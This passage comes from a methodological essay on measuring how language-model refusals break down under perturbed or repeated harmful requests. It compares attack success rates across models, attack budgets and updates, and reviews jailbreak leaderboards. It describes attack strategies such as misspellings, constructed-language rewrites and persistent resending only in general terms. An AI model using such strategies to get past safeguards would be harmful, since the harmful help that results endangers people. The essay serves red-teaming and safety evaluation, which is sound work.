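The pooled ASR is the same in both cases, but the results for individual requests differ. At level 3 in the sudden case, five requests always get harmful assistance and five never do. In the gradual case, every request gets it on some attempts and not on others. A developer could respond to the sudden case by studying the requests that break first. In the gradual case, no requests break before the others, and anyone who keeps trying will probably succeed.

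Even with one answer per request at each level, a tester can get a clue to which case applies by following each request across the levels. In the sudden case, a request that has received harmful assistance is never refused at a higher level. In the gradual case, the chance of such a reversal, with harmful assistance at one level and none at the next, is 0.1 × 0.7 between levels 1 and 2, 0.3 × 0.5 between levels 2 and 3, and so on. These chances add up to an average of 0.44 reversals per request, or about four among the ten requests. The chance of seeing none is about 0.5%.

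However, a reversal can also occur because a request becomes unreadable at a higher level, or because the tool happens to damage its key words less. Collecting repeated answers to exactly the same text avoids both problems.

Real requests probably fall between the two extremes. Larsen found inconsistent answers to a sizeable minority of plain harmful requests, so those don't behave like clean steps even without perturbation (level 0). The rest got consistent answers, but most requests may be far from breaking at that level. Only repeated trials on the steep part of the curve can show how suddenly they break.

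A tester can also plot the breaking points directly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make decisions about short texts, plots the share of decisions that had not yet changed after each number of typos. For refusals, the equivalent is the share of requests that have not received harmful assistance at any level so far. This curve can never rise, so it hides cases where the model goes back to refusing a request. The tester should therefore show the ordinary ASR curve beside it.

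## Whether thresholds carry over from one model to another

A full sweep takes a lot of work, which evaluators could avoid by reusing one model's threshold for its successor or for a competitor's model. The claim that a threshold "transfers" could mean any of four things, and each needs different data to support it.

| Claim | What it means | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | Both models reach an ASR of 5% at the same level | Full sweeps of both models with the same texts, judge and number of attempts |
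| Same order of models | The model that is more robust to one perturbation is more robust to others | ASRs for many models under at least two perturbations |
| Same curve shape | One model's curve matches the other's after a shift or a stretch | At least six levels per model, and some models kept out of the fitting |
| Same requests break first | Requests that break early in one model break early in the other | Repeated answers to each request from both models |

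Two models can have the same threshold but fail on different requests. Suppose both are tested on the same 200 requests, and each gives harmful assistance on 10 of them at level 2. If their failures are unrelated, the models would share only 0.5 failing requests on average. A fix for the ten requests that one model fails on would then do almost nothing for the other.

### Does one ranking of models hold?

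The IRIS results of Jiang and colleagues allow a simple test of whether models rank in the same order under different rewrites. They sent the same 105 harmful tasks to six models, once in the constructed language Toki Pona and once rewritten as formal logic. In this table, rank 1 is the lowest ASR.

| Model | ASR in Toki Pona | Rank | ASR in formal logic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 1 | 52.4% | 5 |
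| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5% | 2 | 56.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 3 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 28.6% | 4 | 24.8% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 5 | 18.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 6 | 49.5% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, it is

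$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 50}{6\times 35}\approx-0.43.$$

Six models are too few for a firm estimate of the correlation. About one in five random orderings would give a correlation at least this negative, and the 95% interval is roughly −0.9 to +0.6. Even with 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.8.

The evidence for some individual reversals is much stronger than the evidence for the correlation. In Toki Pona, GPT-4o gave harmful assistance on 3 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 42. In formal logic, GPT-4o did so on 55 and Sonnet on 19. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance, so no single ranking of these two models holds for both perturbations.

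The correlation also depends on the scoring. Under formal logic, 40% of Sonnet's outputs and 57% of Opus's were blocked or empty, and leaving out all such outputs gives a correlation of −0.37. Replacing the judge's Toki Pona labels with the midpoint of the two human readings gives −0.14. Ranking the models by conditional harm rate gives between −0.1 and −0.4, depending on which of two nearly tied models is ranked higher in formal logic. Differences in recovery therefore don't seem to explain the lack of a common order.

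Rankings may carry over better between similar perturbations. The same six models' ASRs in Zulu and Yoruba, two African languages, have a rank correlation of +0.77, although with only six models this could be chance. In Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, three Claude models ranked in the same order under two kinds of automated attack, but the gaps between them were very different. Among attempts that drew a reply, ASRs ranged from 9.7% to 12.1% under one kind and from 0.7% to 9.5% under the other.

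*Brittlebench* reports that, on ordinary tasks, a single perturbation changed the accuracy ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The 63% includes any change in the order, even a swap between two models that were almost tied.

### Opposite directions as context grows

The same perturbation can make one model refuse more and another refuse less. In the long-context study by Hadeliya and colleagues, random padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate and lowered Grok 4 Fast's. The study gives two conflicting figures for Grok at 200,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether the models' ranking had reversed by then or their refusal rates were about equal.

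The study also gives some evidence on whether refusal behavior changes first on the same requests in different models. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals started to rise at shorter padding lengths for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities than for other tasks, but no category of harm was the most affected in every model. The evidence is weak because the test had only 44 tasks, with five or six in each of eight categories.

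How the models were accessed may explain some of the contrast between them. Hadeliya and colleagues reached GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI and the other models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. They note that they couldn't fully separate the models' behaviour from the effects of any filters the providers had added.

### How capability shifts the scale

A more capable model can understand text that a weaker one can't, so the same perturbation level is effectively milder for it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with harmless science questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 transformations designed to get past safeguards and recorded how much accuracy five Claude models lost. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

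Reading ability accounted for much of the difference. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding the text correlated strongly with performance on the questions (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several forms that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Zhu and colleagues also sorted the transformations from least to most damaging, separately for each model. The resulting curves were flat at first and then rose sharply, later in more capable models. Every curve had to rise because of the sorting, so only the position of the rise is informative.

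The study covers one model family, and its accuracy figures come only from harmless questions. In an invented example of how the same effect could change a sweep's results, two models have the same conditional harm rate at every level and differ only in how many requests they recover.

| Level | Conditional harm, both models | Recovery, weaker model | ASR, weaker model | Recovery, stronger model | ASR, stronger model |
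|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% | 3.2% | 98% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 90% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 80% | 40% |

The weaker model never reaches 5%, while the stronger one crosses it at about level 2.2. A developer who applied the weaker model's result, "not reached by level 5", to the stronger model would badly underestimate its vulnerability, even though safety training worked equally well in both. Someone comparing only the ASRs at level 5 might instead conclude that the stronger model's safety training had failed, when the main difference is that it can read the requests.

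Testing harmless control requests at each perturbation level helps separate these explanations. If the new model carries out many more of them at level 5 than the old one did, a likely reason for its higher ASR is that it reads perturbed text better.

### The case for partial transfer

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that results from some models can predict results for others. In each of more than 600 pairs, one language model tried to get another to comply with 50 harmful requests. A pair's attack success rate (ASR) was the highest that any of four automated attacks achieved, with up to 25 attempts per request.

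They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For each target, they fitted a straight line between this gap and the log odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=k\delta+b.$$

This line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The median line across targets, excluding the Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. It predicts an ASR of about 31% when attacker and target have the same score. For an attacker that scores 60%, it predicts an ASR of about 65% against a target that scores 40% and about 5% against one that scores 84%.

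The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on leading closed models that Panfilov and colleagues had left out of the fit. Changing the set of harmful requests made every attacker more successful, but the curves stayed S-shaped. These results support a shared curve shape after rescaling.

The rescaling doesn't give every model the same threshold, because each target's curve still has its own slope and position. The Llama 3 curve lay further to the right than the Qwen2.5 curve, so an attacker needed a larger advantage against Llama 3 to reach the same ASR. Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, were much more robust than their scores predicted. Someone forecasting a new model's ASR would have to guess which family it would resemble.

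The fits are also too imprecise to locate a 5% threshold. In a comparison that included the outliers, the gap explained about 60% of the variation in ASR for an average target. With 50 requests, a 5% ASR is two or three harmful answers.

The horizontal axis is the larger obstacle to using this curve for a perturbation sweep. Panfilov and colleagues varied the strength of the attacker, not the amount of perturbation, and their attacks mimicked human testers, who write readable text. Against a given attacker, more capable targets were generally harder to break. When the text is heavily obscured, a more capable target may be easier to break, because it can read more of the requests. A tester therefore can't use the curve to predict even whether a perturbation threshold will rise or fall as models improve.

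A sweep would need its own version of this test. A tester could describe each level by how well a model still carries out harmless requests at that level, fit curves to some models, and check whether the curves predict the thresholds of other models. The invented example shows why this might fail. Each of its two models recovers 80% of requests at some level, but the conditional harm rate at that level is 4% for the weaker model and 50% for the stronger one.

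### Predicting a new model from a few answers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict ASRs for 79 models from a small number of test prompts, or probes. One of their methods was a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each model *i* a vulnerability *v*ᵢ and each prompt *j* a difficulty *d*ⱼ, and the chance that the prompt succeeds is

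$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_i-d_j)}}.$$

The Rasch model assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every language model, which is close to claiming that the same requests break first in each. With five probes, its predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the raw success rate on the probes and results from models that behaved similarly reduced the error to 10.8 points. These figures count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

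An error of that size is acceptable for deciding which models to test first, but too large for finding where a curve crosses 5%. The evidence on request order is also indirect, because a model's overall rate can be predictable even if different prompts succeed against it. Franco found that the weak spots of the three Claude models barely overlapped. Opus 4.8 was weak on some technical topics where the two newer models almost never failed. The two findings are compatible if overall vulnerability matters most in a large and varied group of models, while topic matters more among a few strong ones.

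Knowing a model's family or provider is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is more stable within model families than across them. On one dataset, for example, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% in Llama models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. But Panfilov and colleagues found that later Llama releases lost the unusual robustness of the early ones. Two versions can therefore behave alike on ordinary prompts and still differ under attack. With only five probes, Helm and colleagues' combined method also predicted a model's ASR better than the average ASR of other models from the same provider did.

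### Why a threshold expires

A threshold applies to a model as it was served when tested, and a later update can raise or lower it. On requests given to all three of Franco's models, the attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the later Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model in the Fable 5.1 round, which may explain part of the increase. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

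More refusals after an update don't necessarily mean better safety. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology research prompts with a benchmark called *RefusalBench* (unrelated to the *RefusalBench* on flawed source documents). A measure of how well refusals separated riskier prompts from benign ones was 65% lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

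Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's developer interface. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A single changed answer is much weaker evidence of an update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain the failure.

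The threshold also depends on how users reach the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One model refused in all 15 runs through one interface, but the same version rated the claim without refusing through the developer interface. Providers may add filters or system prompts to one route and not another. If a filter blocks most of the high-level requests in a sweep, the low ASR describes the filtered service and may not hold for a company that reaches the model by another route.

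Reasoning settings can change the shape of a curve as well as its position. *A Calibrated Instrument* trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers stayed about as safe as after training on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose. The experiment varied training data rather than a perturbation, but a tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have seen a late jump in harm and missed the gradual rise that occurred with reasoning off.

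In Zhu and colleagues' study, extended reasoning helped models keep their accuracy under heavier transformations. In a refusal sweep, it might lower the ASR by helping a model notice that a request is harmful, or raise it by helping the model decode a request that it would otherwise have misread.

Better attackers are a reason to retest even a model that hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues advise re-evaluating deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out, because people can use it to write attacks. Repeating the old sweep wouldn't detect this risk, because it would use the same texts.

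### Rechecking an old threshold

A tester can often find out whether an old threshold still holds without running every level again. In the invented sweep of 200 requests, the ASR was 4% at level 2, 18% at level 3 and 5% at level 6. A recheck could use four of the seven levels:

1. Write down the conditions of the old result, including the model version, access route, system prompt, reasoning setting, temperature, judge and number of attempts.
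2. Send the stored texts again at level 0, at levels 2 and 3 on either side of the threshold, and at level 6. Include the harmless controls.
3. If the old model is still available, run it alongside the new one in random order and have the same judge label both sets of answers.
4. Count the requests that changed outcome in each direction at each level.
5. Add some new requests, in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.
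6. Run a full sweep if the result at any level falls outside limits set in advance.

Level 6 is included because a more capable model may be able to read texts that the old one couldn't. If the ASR rises only at that level, the threshold may be unchanged, but the peak has probably moved or grown.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, also recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions:

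$$D_{t,t+1}=P\left(g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right),$$

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*. This share is rarely zero even without an update, so the tester needs a null test of one version as a baseline. The direction of the changes matters as well, since ten new failures and ten new refusals would leave the ASR unchanged.

Suppose that after an update, the number of level 2 requests that get harmful assistance rises from 8 to 20, with 15 new failures and 3 old ones gone. If the update had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. The ASR at level 2 is now 10%, so the old threshold is probably too high and the tester should run a full sweep.

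A result with no net change is harder to use. If 4 requests fail for the first time and 4 stop failing, the ASR stays at 4%, but the 95% interval for the change is about 2.8 percentage points either way, so the true rate at level 2 could have risen above 5%. To rule that out, the tester would need more requests at level 2. Extra requests at levels 0 and 6 wouldn't help.

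## Comparing a sweep with a single-shot attack success rate

Suppose a tester runs two models at level 3 only, and each gives harmful assistance on 30% of the requests. Full sweeps of these two invented models could still look like this:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, model A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| ASR, model B | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 90% |

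Model A helps with 30% of plain requests, so its developer has to improve how it handles ordinary text. Model B refuses every plain request but stops refusing as the text becomes more perturbed. With the earlier weights for ordinary traffic (90% of harmful requests at level 0, 8% at level 1 and 2% at level 2), model A helps with 30% of harmful requests and model B with 0.7%. Someone who can choose the level gets help with 30% from model A and 90% from model B. The two models tie on the single score at level 3, even though model B is much safer against accidental noise and much less safe against deliberate disguise.

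That score also depends heavily on the tester's choice of level 3. Model B would have scored 15% one level lower and 55% one level higher.

Adding a baseline helps, as in the "Resilience Gap" reported by MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The gap is the difference between a model's rate of acceptable answers at baseline and under attack. At level 3 it would be zero for model A and 30 percentage points for model B. It would also be 30 points for a third model whose failure rate rose from 0% to 30% and stayed there, so measuring two levels still doesn't show how often a model fails at higher ones.

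### What a single score does better

The most obvious advantage of a single-shot rate is its lower cost. With 200 requests, a single-shot test takes 200 answers and a seven-level sweep takes 1,400, before any controls or repeats. Time may be even scarcer than money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

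A tester who can collect 1,400 answers might still prefer to collect them all at one level. At an ASR of 30%, 1,400 different requests give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for 200. A tester checking whether a new version is worse than the old one under one fixed condition can therefore detect a much smaller difference by using a single level.

Single scores are also easier to compare across many models, provided the conditions are the same. A sweep needs an agreed scale, and none exists for refusals.

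The third advantage, and the most important for security, is that a single-shot test can use the strongest attack the tester knows, even if that attack can't be graded by strength. Many attacks have no natural weak version, so they can't provide the levels a sweep needs. A model with a flat curve under typing errors may fail badly under an attack that involves no typing errors, and only a test with that attack will reveal that failure.

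Which model looks safer can depend on the attack, though. In one comparison, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tests a small open model, Qwen3-4B, against a version with extra safety training. Under an attack in which a second model keeps revising the request, the ASR was 98% for the ordinary model and 75% for the safety-trained one. Under an attack that uses the target's internal gradients, the ASR was 36% for the ordinary model and 67% for the safety-trained one. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) likewise reports that leading closed models rank differently in single-message tests than in longer conversations. It concludes that a single-message ASR alone may not be enough to base security decisions on.

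### The neighbourhood of a refusal

Thomas Heverin's *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (January 2026) gives the clearest numbers on how much a model's answers can change when a prompt it refused is slightly reworded. Heverin started with prompts that the models had refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, so testing only the original prompts would have given an attack success rate of 0%. The 25 rewordings of each prompt produced 3,274 usable answers, which Heverin labelled by hand.

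| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Full compliance | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Partial compliance | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Original prompts with at least one failure | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Both models refused over 94% of the rewordings, yet more than a quarter of the original prompts failed at least once, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of the prompts. If every prompt had shared GPT-4o's average failure rate of 4.4%, about 67% of them would have failed at least once in 25 tries. Only 18 of the 65 did, an average of about four times each. The type of content requested mattered more than the style of rewording. Requests for ransomware text failed 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never failed with either model.

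Some of these failures are milder than the word suggests. Partial compliance means that the model refused but included meaningful information about the thing requested, which may or may not be usable. Some rewordings also asked for a more general or limited answer, so a model could comply with them without providing what the original prompt asked for. Since every run used a reworded prompt, the study can't show how many prompts would have failed if Heverin had sent the original 25 times. It also doesn't give a level at which refusals start to break, because the rewordings aren't ordered by strength.

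### When the safest-looking model isn't

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, compared static scores with scores under perturbation for four small open models. A "static" score here is the rate of compliance with harmful requests in their original form. They then measured compliance with misspelled versions of the requests:

| Model | Original requests | Misspelled requests | Change (points) |
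|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.7% | 54.4% | +31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 25.8% | −1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8% | 48.0% | +11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.4% | 62.5% | +20.1 |

Anyone choosing a model by the static score would pick OLMo, but it drops to third place once the requests contain misspellings. Translating the requests into Chinese or French raised OLMo's compliance about as much as misspelling did, while framing them as role play lowered it by 10 points.

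Cheon and colleagues also tested whether compliance stayed below a preset limit of 40%. They calculated that the test would need 79 samples for OLMo and 159 for Llama, which started closer to the limit. Llama passed under misspelling and OLMo didn't. With samples of that size, the 29-point gap between the two models has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 42 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

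This still compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether OLMo's compliance jumps with the first few misspellings or climbs steadily with each one. A developer deciding whether ordinary typos are a problem would need to know which.

### Strength and number of attempts

A person whose request is refused can disguise it more heavily or send it again. A sweep measures the effect of heavier disguise, while repeated attempts at one level of disguise measure the effect of resending. The two effects are easy to confuse because both can raise the number of requests that eventually get harmful assistance.

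If a request has a probability *p* of getting harmful assistance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

At *p* = 1%, that comes to about 63% after 100 attempts. But a single-shot ASR of 1% doesn't mean every request has a 1% chance of succeeding. The table shows three invented models with the same single-shot ASR.

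| How the 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One request in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the third model, persistence gains an attacker nothing. In the first, it eventually defeats the safeguards on almost any request.

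Real models can be closer to the first row than a low score suggests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, collecting 100 answers to each, and its rubric judge gave a success rate of 50%. With a single answer per request, the same judge found no harmful assistance. One of the researchers read the repeated answers informally and put the rate at 42%. A uniform failure rate of only 0.7% per answer would be enough to produce the 50%, and a single-shot test of 50 requests would then show 0% about 70% of the time.

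The researchers suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They do not establish how much of the increase is an artefact of sampling so many answers, some of which were incoherent.

The practical approach is to vary perturbation level and number of attempts separately. A tester can send each request once at every level for the main sweep, then choose two or three levels and collect about 20 answers per request at each. Plotting the share of requests broken against the number of attempts gives a second curve. If this curve keeps rising at level 0, repeated attempts are breaking refusals without any perturbation, and work on perturbed text won't fix that.

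### Attempt budgets and rankings

The number of attempts allowed can change which of two attacks looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on the Vicuna model. One places the request in a fictional scenario and originally got one answer per request. The other repeatedly rewords the request, and it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each.

| Setup | Fictional scenario | Rewording |
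|---|---|---|
| Original: one answer against five searches | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: at most five candidate answers for each | 66% | 16% |

Rewording led by 32 points before the revision, but the fictional scenario led by 50 points after it. The revision also gave the rewording attack fewer answers to choose from and only one starting point instead of five, so the reversal may not be due to the number of attempts alone. The researchers ran each setup once, on 50 requests.

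Larger budgets don't always change how attacks rank. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), a study of text classifiers, raised the budget beyond its usual 2,000 queries. Some attacks stopped improving while others found more failures, but the ranking stayed the same. Those attacks all started with a generous budget, though, while the fictional attack on Vicuna started with a single try.

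A sweep needs the same care. In the invented sweep of 200 requests, each request gets seven attempts, one per level. The fair comparison is with some other use of seven attempts, or of 1,400 answers in total:

| Use of 1,400 answers | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| 200 requests, once at each of seven levels | Where the ASR starts to rise and where it peaks |
| 1,400 requests, once each at level 4 | The ASR at level 4, to within about 2.5 points |
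| 200 requests, seven times each at level 4 | How much persistence adds at level 4 |

Suppose the tester counts a request as broken if it gets harmful assistance at any level. If all requests are equally likely to break at any given level and the attempts are independent, the sweep breaks 63% of them, compared with a single-shot ASR of 35% at level 4. Most of this difference comes from making seven attempts instead of one. Seven attempts at level 4 would break 95%, more than the sweep does, because several of the sweep's attempts are at levels where the model hardly ever fails.

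The opposite can happen if each request always gets the same outcome at a given level. Seven attempts at level 4 would then break 35% of requests. The sweep would break at least that many, and possibly far more, because it also includes requests that break only at other levels. Either way, a sweep is for finding the shape of the curve, and it's often an inefficient way to obtain as many harmful answers as possible.

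Equal numbers of queries may still hide unequal effort, since some attacks require hundreds of calculations for each message they send. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore put computing work on the horizontal axis. Their measure of robustness is a threshold:

$$C_{@\tau}=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\right\}.$$

Here λ is the number of steps the attacker may take, *R̂*(λ) is the share of requests broken within that many steps, and *C̄*(λ) is the average compute used per request. With τ set to 50%, the result is the compute needed to break half of the requests. If an attack doesn't break half of them within ten steps, the paper reports the value as infinite, much as a threshold in a sweep is recorded as "not reached".

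A sweep distinguishes models with nearly equal attack success rates (ASRs). After ten steps of the attack that revises requests, the ASR was 99% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 97% for the one with 7 billion. Breaking refusals on half the requests took 2.5 times as much work for the larger model.

Part of that difference may have little to do with safety, because the count includes the computation needed to run the target model, and larger models need more. This is clearest for the gradient attack, where breaking half the requests took 20 times as much computation for the larger model. Each step of that attack runs the target more than a hundred times, so a model with 14 times as many parameters takes roughly 14 times as much computation to attack, even if it breaks after the same number of steps. Reporting the number of steps alongside the computation would separate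 the effect of model size from the model's resistance to the attack.

### What public evaluators report

Most current public scores are single numbers, but they measure quite different things.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, is closest to a single-shot ASR. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models. As of early December 2026, the chemical score was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 49 attempts for a 50% chance of breaking Astra and about 12 for Neon. The scores alone can't show whether that assumption holds, so the number of attempts needed could be much higher for most requests and much lower for a few.

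Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a Safety Index on 1 December. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which tests refusals under common attack techniques. It combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, giving refusals more weight, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

Merging the two rates can give different models the same score. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a weighting chosen here for illustration, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80%, and so does one that refuses 75% and answers 90%. Artificial Analysis also accesses models differently, testing closed ones through their developers' own services and running open ones locally without safety classifiers. This is a reasonable imitation of what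 a motivated person could do with each, but a gap between a closed and an open model may come from the filters around the closed one.

The nonprofit FAR.AI reports a dollar figure that is much closer to a sweep threshold. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate what an attacker would spend on average to find one universal jailbreak, which they define as an attack that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They built attacks by combining known techniques at random and tried 1,000 of them on each of four leading models in July 2026. They also tried 500 attacks that experts had put together.

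| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The threshold here is how much an attacker would need to spend to expect a method that works on more than 75% of requests. It is measured in dollars, which are a real unit, unlike perturbation levels. Other ways of calculating the costs changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

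The last two costs are lower bounds, because finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%. All four costs also assume an attacker who searches at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of experts' attacks were universal, compared with 6% of random ones, so an expert would need far fewer tries. Because of the 75% cut-off, a model on which hundreds of attacks work for 70% of requests would look as robust as one on which they never work.

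*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls FAR.AI's leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests leave out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and FAR.AI deliberately withheld some others. Failing is more informative than passing, because the attacks are readily available and other developers already use defences that stop them.

### What a sweep report must state

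A reader needs enough detail to tell what a threshold applies to and to repeat the test. The main items are these:

| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of testing, access route, filters, system prompt and reasoning setting |
| Scale | What varies, how strong each level was when measured, and how many texts kept their meaning |
| Requests | How many, on which topics, and whether the tester screened them for refusal |
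| Attempts | Answers per request at each level, any stopping rule, and the seeds and temperature |
| Scoring | What counts as harmful assistance, and the judge's error rates at each level |
| Results | Counts of every outcome at every level, including recovery and the harmless controls |
| Threshold | The target rate, the interval, the method of estimation, and whether the tester chose them in advance |

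Test dates are easy to leave out, but a model's behaviour can change within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a benchmark with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores were flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. If a report named that model without giving the test date, readers couldn't tell which behaviour it described.

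It also helps to publish one row of single-shot results, with one attempt at level 0 and one at the level where the ASR peaks, so that readers can compare the model with others that nobody has swept.

### Using a sweep in a release decision

A sweep can justify delaying a release more easily than going ahead with one, because it gives only a lower bound on what a determined adversary could obtain. It can support a release when the claim is narrow, such as that ordinary typing errors don't weaken refusals, or that an update breaks no earlier than the model it replaces. For either claim, the developer should set the limit before the run and require the whole 95% interval to fall within it. If the ASR at level 2 had to be below 5%, the 4% in the invented sweep wouldn't pass, because its interval reached 7.7%. Bringing the whole interval below 5% with the same 4% ASR would take more than 1,800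 requests instead of 200.

The timing of a refusal test matters as much as its precision. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing that led to a change before launch, although it wasn't a graded sweep. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test, and released the model on 17 November.

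The variants with full production safeguards refused the task throughout. Testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model itself, which would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers. A sweep meant to inform a release should cover both configurations if the developer can provide them. With only four days, a tester could run a few levels first, then test more levels around any sharp rise.

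The ASR also doesn't measure how much the harmful answers would help someone. A 2% ASR on requests for dangerous biological help may be a stronger reason to hold back a model than a 30% ASR on requests for insulting jokes. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. A threshold helps assess ease of deployment, since a model that breaks at level 1 takes less work to exploit than one that breaks at level 5, but it doesn't measure the capability a jailbreak provides.

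### Training to the scale and publishing the breaking level

Once a threshold influences releases, developers have a reason to improve it directly. A developer could generate thousands of requests with the same perturbation tool and train the model to refuse them. The curve would flatten, and part of the improvement might be real. But the model might have learned to recognise that tool's particular errors, which only perturbations of a kind the developer hasn't seen would reveal. Or it might have learned to refuse any text that looks damaged, which harmless controls would reveal.

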